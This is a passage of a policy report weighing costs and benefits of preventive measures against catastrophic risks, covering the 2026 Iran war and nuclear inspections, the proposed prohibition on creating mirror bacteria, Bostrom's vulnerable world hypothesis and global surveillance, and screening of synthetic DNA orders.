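American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after talks in Geneva ended without a deal. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran fired missiles and drones across the region and nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had been passing. After a ceasefire in April, the United States blockaded Iranian ports. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in which Iran repeated that it would not seek nuclear weapons and agreed to discuss its uranium. The deal collapsed within weeks, largely over who controlled the strait. The war was still unresolved in late November.

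The estimates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026), Wyoming Public Media's *Here's how much the Iran war cost* (2026), and The Straits Times.

| Cost of the 2026 war | Estimate | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|
| American military operations | $38bn | 1 August |
| American consumers and taxpayers | $132bn | Mid-June |
| Economic damage in Iran, according to its government | $270bn | April ceasefire |
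| Deaths in Iran | 3,636, including 1,701 civilians | 7 April |
| Deaths in Lebanon, where Israel fought Iran's ally Hezbollah | 3,826 | Mid-June |
| Deaths in the American armed forces | 18 | 15 September |

The first two rows of the table probably overlap. The table also leaves out most of the cost to other countries, some of which had to ration fuel. The World Bank cut its forecast of world growth for 2026 to 2.5%, the lowest since the pandemic. *Iran survived 3 months of war. Can it survive the aftermath?* (Hussain, 2026) reports that the war pushed four million people in Iran into poverty.

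The damage in Iran and the cost to American consumers and taxpayers come to about $400 billion. Roughly 7,500 deaths add $107 billion at the American value of a statistical life. A nuclear attack that killed 500,000 people would cost about $7.1 trillion by the same measure. By this rough estimate, the war would have to lower the probability of such an attack by about 7 percentage points to break even, if preventing one were its only benefit.

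The intelligence estimates suggest that it did much less than that in its first two months, since the time to a finished weapon didn't change. Most of the strikes targeted missiles, ships and commanders, although Israel hit some important nuclear sites. The White House replies that the war destroyed the defence industry Iran had used to shield its nuclear work, and Vice President Vance has said that the United States is also denying Iran the money to rebuild. Both effects could lengthen the delay, but they are hard to measure. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that American intelligence analysts doubted in July that further strikes would soften Iran's negotiating position.

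The $38 billion that the United States had spent on military operations by August would pay for the IAEA's safeguards worldwide for more than 200 years.

### What inspectors can still verify

Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. After the first strikes, they lost access to the bombed sites but kept some access elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), published the day before the second war, reports that they had visited each undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction. At Isfahan they had to rely on satellite images, which showed vehicles at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium.

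Inspectors can now verify even less. They visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but had seen no other facility by the time of the IAEA's 13 November report, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council that September, for the first time in 20 years.

The biggest unknown is the location of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. This stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's rough measure of 25 kilograms each. The agency believes that about half of the stock was in the tunnels at Isfahan. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium is unaccounted for. Iran says that its enriched uranium is under rubble and that it has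 no plan to dig it out, but it refuses to send the material abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

Grossi has seen no sign that Iran is repairing the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Satellites can show construction at a known site but not what is inside a tunnel, and they are of little use if nobody knows where to look. A secret plant could be fairly small, because uranium at 60% needs little further enrichment.

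Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says the IAEA can't demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had told the Security Council in June 2025 that armed attacks on nuclear facilities should never take place. But Iran also complains more broadly that inspections help its enemies choose targets, a concern that any government expecting an attack would have. Force therefore has a drawback that no budget includes, because it gives the target a reason to shut out the inspectors who could show whether the force had worked.

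### Do attacks delay a bomb or hasten it?

The longest-running argument about air strikes on nuclear sites concerns Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, before it had started running, because Israel's government feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Supporters of the attack point out that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no bomb ten years later, when it fought the United States after invading Kuwait.

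Critics reply that Osirak was a poor source of plutonium, and that French engineers and IAEA inspectors would have noticed any serious attempt to misuse it. In 2011 the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had only drifted towards a weapons option before the attack, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to order a determined secret programme to enrich uranium instead of using a reactor. The programme employed thousands of people and went largely unnoticed until 1991. Also in 2011, Hal Brands and David Palkki used captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam had wanted a bomb before 1981. Both accounts can be true. The attack closed a slow, visible route to the bomb and made Iraq try harder on a hidden one. Nobody knows which effect was larger, because it took another war to stop the hidden programme.

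Syria is a better example for supporters of force. Israel destroyed a secret reactor there in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. But Syria had depended on North Korean help and had no enrichment industry, while Iran has thousands of trained people and can make its own centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* argues that Iran will keep its expertise, and probably its key materials, even if its facilities are destroyed. No public evidence so far shows that the attacks on Iran have hastened a bomb, but without inspectors, that is not very reassuring.

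### Preventive war

A few people in the early Cold War wanted to go further and fight the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten war if Moscow kept refusing international control. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking early. In August 1950 the US navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for Americans to become "aggressors for peace". The administration disowned the speech, and the air force suspended a general who had told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week.

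The argument for preventive war had some logic, since a war that was bound to come would be less terrible while only one side had many bombs. But American planners doubted that they could win quickly. A military study in 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people without forcing a surrender, and Soviet troops could then have overrun Western Europe. At the current American value of a statistical life, those deaths alone come to up to $38 trillion. They would have been certain, even though the war they were meant to prevent might never have happened. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper for President Truman, said that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. President Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in 1954.

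Before China had tested a bomb, the Kennedy administration considered bombing its nuclear facilities and asked whether Moscow would cooperate, but the Soviet leaders weren't interested. A 1964 State Department study concluded that China would probably rebuild after an attack, and that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage an attack would cause. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb the next month and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992.

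## Mirror bacteria: a prohibition before the technology exists

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two versions that are mirror images of each other, like a left glove and a right glove, a property called chirality. All known life uses the same versions, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed building blocks in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would be a cell with all of these molecules reversed. Evolution can't produce one because it works in small steps, and the molecules would all have to be reversed at once. But chemists can already make single mirror molecules, and biologists are learning to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Someone who combined the two skills might one day build one.

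Nobody is close to making mirror bacteria. In December 2024 a group of leading biologists asked that nobody ever try, unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. This is the first case in this report in which the request for a ban came before the technology. People had used CFCs for half a century before governments agreed to limit them, and the plan to control atomic energy came after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities.

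### Why natural defences might not work

Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror molecule has the wrong shape. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that mirror bacteria could therefore get past many of the defences of people, animals and plants. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system usually kills them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might leave them alone. With so few natural enemies, they could spread like an invasive species. The scientists could not rule out deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

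Experiments on mirror molecules show, for example, that mirror proteins don't reliably provoke antibodies, but nobody has observed how an immune system responds to a whole mirror cell. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) reports on a January 2025 meeting of British experts, who thought that reversed molecules might also stop the bacterium from causing disease in some of the usual ways. They didn't know whether this would outweigh the weaker immune response. They thought even modest growth could do harm, because the bacteria would take up space, oxygen and nutrients much as a tumour does.

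Another reason for doubt is that many nutrients have the wrong handedness for a mirror cell. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington expected mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones and questioned raising the alarm so early. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would have fewer usable nutrients, but reply that some nutrients have no handedness and that many environments contain enough of these for common bacteria to grow.

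Researchers handled risky microbes in recombinant DNA work by using more secure laboratories or weaker strains. Adamala and colleagues reject both approaches for mirror bacteria, because accidents happen even in high-security laboratories and a weakened strain could regain its strength through evolution or human error. Anyone who had a weakened strain could also remove its safeguards fairly easily. Medicine would help only a little, since a few existing antibiotics might cure a patient but nobody could treat a whole forest with them.

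### The scientists who gave up their own project

About 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to look for daring ideas that the US National Science Foundation should fund, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate, according to Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The same year, the foundation awarded nearly $4 million to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Ornes reports that the charity Open Philanthropy also began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT in 2019 to study biological risks, including mirror life.

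Kate Adamala and John Glass had started work on a mirror cell at about that time. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they write that they rarely call for a ban on research but want one here. Adamala explains the change of mind in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology. Each researcher had been working on one part of the problem, and nobody on the team knew enough ecology or medicine to see the danger. She says they learned of it in time by luck.

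Thirty-eight people from nine countries, including two Nobel laureates, signed the 2024 warning, which came with a 299-page technical report. Neal Devaraj of UC San Diego and Farren Isaacs of Yale were among them, although their universities had received the 2019 grants. Most of the signatories had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major risk.

The signatories asked that no institution permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, even weakened ones, and that funders openly refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to prevent the creation of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, two steps that would come shortly before a living cell. Sellers or regulators might monitor purchases of the raw materials. The signatories recommended no new limits on the study of mirror molecules for drugs and wanted most work on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

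The Congressional Research Service calls the proposed stop a moratorium, but it has no end date and is in practice a prohibition. It would lift only if someone found compelling evidence that mirror life was safe, and the British experts thought many of the risks would remain unclear unless somebody made it. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate, sounded less firm than some other signatories. He told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that better experimental evidence should come first, and then "maybe" policies to slow or block anyone trying to make mirror bacteria. Researchers can collect some of that evidence safely by testing how immune systems react to single mirror molecules.

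### From a warning to an American funding ban

The scientific meetings of 2025 largely supported the request. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at a conference held fifty years after Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life. In June the Institut Pasteur hosted a conference in Paris, and the chair of its ethics committee, Margaret Buckingham, said afterwards that "research to create mirror life should not be pursued". Meetings followed in Manchester and at the US National Academies that September. UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a worldwide moratorium.

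International bodies agreed that mirror life was dangerous but had no power to ban it. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), it has few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. The United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* proposes a global forum to agree on red lines.

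Funding has been easier to restrict than research itself. Several American funders have said they won't support work aimed at mirror life, according to The Biologist. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its list of topics with a risk of misuse.

The strictest rule so far is a footnote in the U.S. Government's July 2026 policy that bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. Universities that take federal money for life sciences must also report any such research they do with other money. The policy does not forbid purely computational work, such as designing an organism on a computer, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concern. Companies that receive no federal money don't have to follow the policy, but ignoring it may hurt their chances of getting federal funding and contracts later. The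 Chinese news site Huxiu noted in September that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life.

Proposals for closing these gaps resemble the milder measures used elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. According to the Russian-language site KZ24, *The Economist* suggested similar checks, along with limits on AI systems that could help with such research.

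### Why the ban met so little resistance

So far the prohibition has cost very little. No company sells, and no patient needs, a product that depends on mirror bacteria. The known American grants came to $4 million, and some of the scientists who stood to lose such funding asked for the ban. DuPont, by contrast, had factories at stake when governments restricted CFCs.

The main practical use for mirror bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which are attractive as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends not to react to them. WHO expects that chemists could make enough of them without living cells. The British experts were less optimistic because chemists can't yet produce some of the most promising mirror molecules in large amounts, which is a major reason for interest in mirror organisms. A ban would therefore sacrifice little only if chemists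 get better at making these molecules.

The benefits of mirror bacteria would have to be enormous to justify allowing them, though. At the American value of a statistical life, the lives of eight billion people are worth about $114 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all would be worth $114 billion, thirty times the cost of the Human Genome Project. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, because nobody has a sound estimate, and the value of a statistical life was never meant for extinction. Still, anyone who wants to allow mirror bacteria has to claim either very large benefits or a risk far smaller than one in a million.

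Gardiner's narrow precautionary rule also fits this case well. There are no reliable probabilities, there is little to gain, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. The only one of the rule's conditions in dispute is that the threat be realistic, which Ellington questions.

Agreement was also easier because the technology was far off. The signatories thought it was at least a decade away, and the British experts said decades. It would also be expensive to develop. The technical report compared a ten-year effort to the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion, while The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025) gives about half a billion dollars over ten to thirty years. Either sum is far more than an ordinary laboratory could afford. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that agreement will get harder as the technology develops. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*,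 Glass imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror life is completely safe because the company will keep it contained. A ban at that point would face opposition from shareholders.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) adds that nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, whereas mirror bacteria appear to offer no substantial benefit. That is a good reason to expect less resistance from governments, but some could still misjudge their interests. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that someone might dismiss the scientists' concerns or believe mirror life could be a controllable weapon. They advise the United States to work with China first, and to promise never to develop mirror life even if it suspects another country is doing so. In 1946 Truman would not give up American bombs before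 controls were in place, but it is much easier to promise not to develop a weapon that would also kill its owner's population.

Funding may be another reason for the lack of dissent. At a June 2026 debate described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), participants discussed who was paying for each side. American, Chinese and European public funders had supported the early science, while much of the recent campaign against mirror bacteria had links to philanthropies concerned with human extinction. No comparable organisation was paying people to defend mirror bacteria, so the agreement may look stronger than it is. But funding hardly explains why scientists who already had grants for the work turned against it.

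### How far back to draw the line

Most of the remaining argument is about research that stops short of a living mirror cell. If only the cell were banned, scientists could do everything except the last step, and almost anyone in the field could then finish the job. But it would be absurd to ban everything that might help, because, as Evans, Callender and three colleagues (2025) point out, all of biochemistry produces knowledge that might help. All five oppose making mirror bacteria, and two of them, Devaraj and Isaacs, had signed the *Science* warning. The group thought the warning gave too little guidance on which earlier work could continue, and described five points where research might stop. Two of these involve the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins.

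| Research stops before | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome made from scratch | Gives up knowledge of how cells make proteins, and better protein drugs |
| A mirror ribosome | Gives up a possible way to make mirror drugs |
| Mirror machinery enclosed in a membrane or cell wall | Very close to a cell, so scientists or companies with money invested might press on |
| A mirror cell that can reproduce | Leaves little reason to do the work that leads up to it |
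| A mirror cell that can live outside the laboratory | Relies on safeguards that may fail |

Moving up from the third line to the second sacrifices a possible source of drugs, but keeps researchers well away from a living mirror cell, which can't function without a ribosome. Moving up again to the first line, the strictest, would sacrifice much more, because it would restrict ordinary biology that has nothing to do with mirror life, and it would mostly just add distance. Evans and colleagues endorse no single line, but they suggest that the mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now, partly because everyone would know when a scientist had crossed it. WHO says some scientists already treat it as a red line. Others don't, and participants at a Washington workshop that October were divided about it, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life*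 (2025).

The British experts considered a different limit, on the length of mirror DNA. Drug researchers mostly need short strands, whereas a genome is very long. The limit would hinder people who want to store computer data in long strands of mirror DNA because it is durable.

Zhu (2025), whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, objects to how quickly the discussion turned to hard limits on basic research. Dozens of groups, some at drug companies, have studied these molecules for thirty years, and Zhu wants a careful review of what is known before anyone restricts them. Zhu has an obvious stake, but the objection is fair against the broader proposals, because banning a method of making drugs would hinder drug development even if the method would never have led to a mirror cell.

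A RAND scientist replying to Evans and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology wants a much wider gap, like a firebreak, between permitted research and mirror bacteria. Checkpoints work only on researchers who are willing to stop at them. Someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe would not stop, but at present could not do the long and expensive groundwork alone. The scientist argues that legitimate laboratories should keep mirror bacteria out of that person's reach by not doing the groundwork, even if that means giving up some useful discoveries.

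How strict the line should be therefore depends partly on whom it is meant to restrain. If the main danger is a careless but law-abiding laboratory, scientists can stop at the mirror ribosome, study the risks, and move the line later if the evidence is reassuring. Moving it is much riskier if the main danger is someone who uses the published results to do harm, because nobody can take back a published method.

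## Universal surveillance and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Mirror bacteria would be slow and expensive to build, so scientists have time to keep a dangerous method from being published. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has asked what governments could do about a discovery that was just as dangerous but cheap and easy to use. One possible answer is to watch everyone in the world all the time.

### The urn of inventions

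In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

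Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but he couldn't have persuaded many of them without telling them why. If the US government had then closed every physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, with constant police raids and executions on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb.

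The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition, which describes the world today, has three features:

- States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose the act.
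- Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that need everyone's cooperation, especially when national security is at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today), a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade, or something equally bad. Bostrom distinguishes four ways it could happen.

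| Type | Bostrom's example | Cause of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | Almost anyone can cause mass destruction, and a few people want to |
| 2a | A nuclear power can strike first without fear of retaliation | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack |
| 2b | The climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing a little damage |
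| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Responsible people go ahead because they have missed a hidden danger |

A sufficiently destructive weapon can create a Type 1 danger without being very easy to make. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions after a single release.

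Physicists have made the kind of mistake that Type 0 requires, even if the scenario sounds far-fetched. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The physicist Michael Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, and admits he implicitly believed it for most of his life. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he warns against trusting intuition on the question. Admiral William Leahy, for example, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off, though he had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy.

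### Why weaker measures might fail

Bostrom reviews the milder responses and concludes that each works against some dangers but not all. Secrecy fails when other scientists can make the same discovery independently. Controls on materials work well for enriched uranium, but they would be useless if the ingredients were already in every home. The threat of punishment deters most people, but not someone who is willing to die.

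Changing people's motives may reduce the risk only slightly, even if it works on many of them. Suppose 1,000 people want to destroy civilisation, and a new technology would let some unknown number of them succeed together. Halving the group to 500 helps only if success takes more than 500 people and no more than 1,000. If the number needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, the chance that it falls in that range is about 10%. Bostrom therefore guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual (the people with such motives) would remove only 5% or 10% of the Type 1 risk.

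Stopping all technological progress would prevent new dangers, but Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He prefers differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In his view, scientists should not work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth an easier route to the bomb, but they should work on ways to detect disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes. Some researchers reply that somebody else will make the dangerous discovery anyway. Bostrom answers that a researcher whose work doesn't even change the date of a discovery is wasting time and money. He adds that a delay of even a month can matter if defences are on the way, though delay is not enough if destruction remains easier than defence.

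That leaves two general remedies, and some dangers would need both. Type 1 vulnerabilities would require states to be able to catch anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Type 2a vulnerabilities would require a world authority that could make governments cooperate, similar to the one Baruch proposed in 1946, because a state that can watch all its citizens may still attack its neighbours.

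### The High-tech Panopticon

A panopticon is a prison designed so that guards can see every inmate. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs monitor the officers.

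Bostrom writes that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1% of its output. At that price, monitoring today's population of about 8.3 billion would cost $1.16 trillion a year, still just under 1% of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. But the $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of what the system would cost. It would provide $1.4 million a year for every 10,000 people, which would have to cover their tags, the storage and analysis of their recordings, and officers on duty day and night.

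The system would be easy to justify at that price. A disaster that killed 1.2 billion people would be a loss of about $17 quadrillion at the American value of a statistical life, so the system would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly risk of such a disaster by one in 15,000. Bostrom adds that it might save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

The $140 covers equipment and operation but not social harms. Bostrom names several, including dictators who become impossible to overthrow and people who grow bland and cautious because everything they say is recorded. He doesn't try to measure these harms, but whether the system is worthwhile depends on them, because a tyranny that nobody could ever end might be as bad as the devastation the system is meant to prevent. If so, a system with a 1% chance of producing such a tyranny would have to lower the chance of devastation by more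 than 1 percentage point to be worth having, however cheap the tags were.

Bostrom argues that if the hypothesis is true, the world could get general protection against Type 1 dangers only through surveillance of this kind. That is one reason in favour of the Panopticon, to be weighed against the others. He doesn't recommend building it, and states that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. Many readers think he does recommend it, which is understandable because his opening summary says that civilisation "would need" worldwide surveillance for such protection, and the qualifications come later. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, also thinks that some critics have misunderstood Bostrom.

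Bostrom argues against waiting for a black ball to appear before building the surveillance system. The system would take years to build, but governments might have only hours or days to respond if, for example, a blogger explained how to turn last week's laboratory result into a weapon. One option is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off.

### Abuse and tyranny

A system on standby is still dangerous, because a later government could switch it on for its own purposes. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent bodies to approve any use, and show each official only what that official needs to know. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. It might,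 but a government could also build the careful system and then remove its safeguards in a panic.

Nielsen doubts that the benefit outweighs the harm, but still thinks it is worth asking whether surveillance could protect liberty. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the typical citizen, and has done surprisingly little harm with that knowledge. Most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight and no competition, so Nielsen thinks surveillance could be designed much better. He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance" and admits that nobody has yet worked out how to achieve it. Apple is a weak precedent, because it can't arrest anyone and its customers can buy another phone.

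Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argues that surveillance could create the enemies it is meant to catch. Heavier policing might drift into totalitarian rule, which would turn more people against humanity and enlarge the apocalyptic residual. Governments would then want even more policing. Ćirković names this cycle after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how often it happens.

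### False alarms

Even if it were run honestly, a system that monitored billions of people would make many mistakes at a small error rate. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. At exactly one in a million, there would be 8,300 such people worldwide. Suppose the system catches 99% of them and wrongly accuses only one innocent person in 1,000 each year. It would accuse about 8.3 million innocent people to find 8,200 plotters, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter.

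Bostrom expects that after losing several great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. That ratio would still put more than 800,000 innocent people in jail. To reach it, the surveillance system could wrongly accuse only one person in 10,000 each year, which is about one mistake per 88 million hours of recordings.

An accusation need not lead to jail. An officer could clear up many cases with a question, and Bostrom mentions milder policies, such as keeping weak suspects away from dangerous equipment or making only people on a watch list wear tags. But the system in the example would also miss 83 plotters. Civilisation might survive if each could destroy one city, but not if each could release a germ that kills billions.

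### Who would want to do it?

Nobody has measured the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. But most terrorists don't want to end civilisation, and very few people have both the wish and the skill to do so.

The risk of an engineered pandemic depends as much on how many people could cause one as on how many would want to. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an estimate by Kevin Esvelt of MIT that about 30,000 people could now assemble a virus capable of causing a pandemic. If one in a million of them wanted to, the expected number of attackers would be 0.03, so there would probably be none. If technology gave the same ability to 30 million people, the expected number would be 30. Governments could concentrate on a small profession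 if only 30,000 people had the ability, but they would have much more reason to consider watching everyone if 30 million did.

### Maps and defences

Ćirković would rather identify black-ball technologies in advance and avoid inventing them. He proposes mapping possible technologies as a tree, in which each invention branches into those it makes possible, so that governments could see which branches lead to danger. He argues that the map need not be complete, just as a mechanic can find a fault without knowing every part of a car. The danger of mirror bacteria was recognized early, which is encouraging, although Adamala credits luck for the warning. A good map would also show attackers where to look. Bostrom similarly notes that risk assessment can itself produce dangerous information.

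Better defences could also make surveillance unnecessary. Vaccines, clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks would protect people from natural diseases as well as deliberate ones. Companies invest too little in them, according to Nielsen, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay. He suggests taxing technologies that put others at risk. Defences also take time to reach everyone. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes that poor countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of COVID-19 vaccines, even though the rollout was the fastest in history.

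A black ball is, by definition, a technology that ordinary defences don't stop. Defences can therefore make it less likely that any real technology fits the definition, but they can't refute Bostrom's conditional claim.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Bostrom suggests that efforts to reduce the danger might start with the fields where a black ball seems most likely. In biotechnology, he favours background checks in some laboratories and tighter control of DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. Governments could restrict synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

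Biologists order synthetic DNA every day to develop drugs and crops. Most suppliers already compare the ordered sequence with those of known germs and toxins, and check that the customer is a genuine researcher. If something looks wrong, an employee investigates before the company makes the DNA. These checks stop very little legitimate activity and intrude only on people who buy a specialised product.

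The sequence check is cheap because free software can do it. Checking customers has been more expensive, but IFP cites a study in which AI cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer with no loss of accuracy. Hovde and colleagues, who want screening to be compulsory, interviewed suppliers and scientists, and nearly all said that the biggest burden was uncertainty about how much screening was enough. Orders are sometimes late as a result, and scientists spend time proving that their work is legitimate.

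According to IFP, a British analysis found that compulsory screening would bring £3.50 of benefits for every £1 spent and a net gain of £150 million a year. Those two figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year. Bostrom's tags would cost Britain more than a hundred times as much, even at the hypothetical $140. The benefit of screening depends on how likely a man-made pandemic is and how far screening reduces that risk, and nobody knows either number well.

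### Gaps in coverage

The main suppliers of synthetic DNA belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders. Hovde and colleagues report that about 20% of orders still go unscreened. No one is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so some suppliers see little reason to pay for checks that mainly benefit other people. Gammack, an executive of a company that screens, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible suppliers lose sales to those that don't screen, and asks Congress to regulate the industry. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that small rivals can't afford, but Hovde and colleagues think this is unlikely here because screening is a small part of a supplier's costs.

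Gammack also fears that one careless supplier can undo everyone else's work. IFP disagrees, and compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. In IFP's model of a would-be attacker, screening achieves almost nothing while few suppliers do it, improves quickly once 50% to 60% take part, and becomes a serious barrier at around 80% of suppliers. That is harder to reach than 80% of orders, because a few large companies fill so many of the orders. The model also assumes that the attacker fears being caught, which may not be true of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

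### The rules in late 2026

American guidance on nucleic acid screening was voluntary from 2010. The Biden administration then made screening a condition of federal research funding, but an order by President Trump in May 2025 overturned that requirement and left the rules uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

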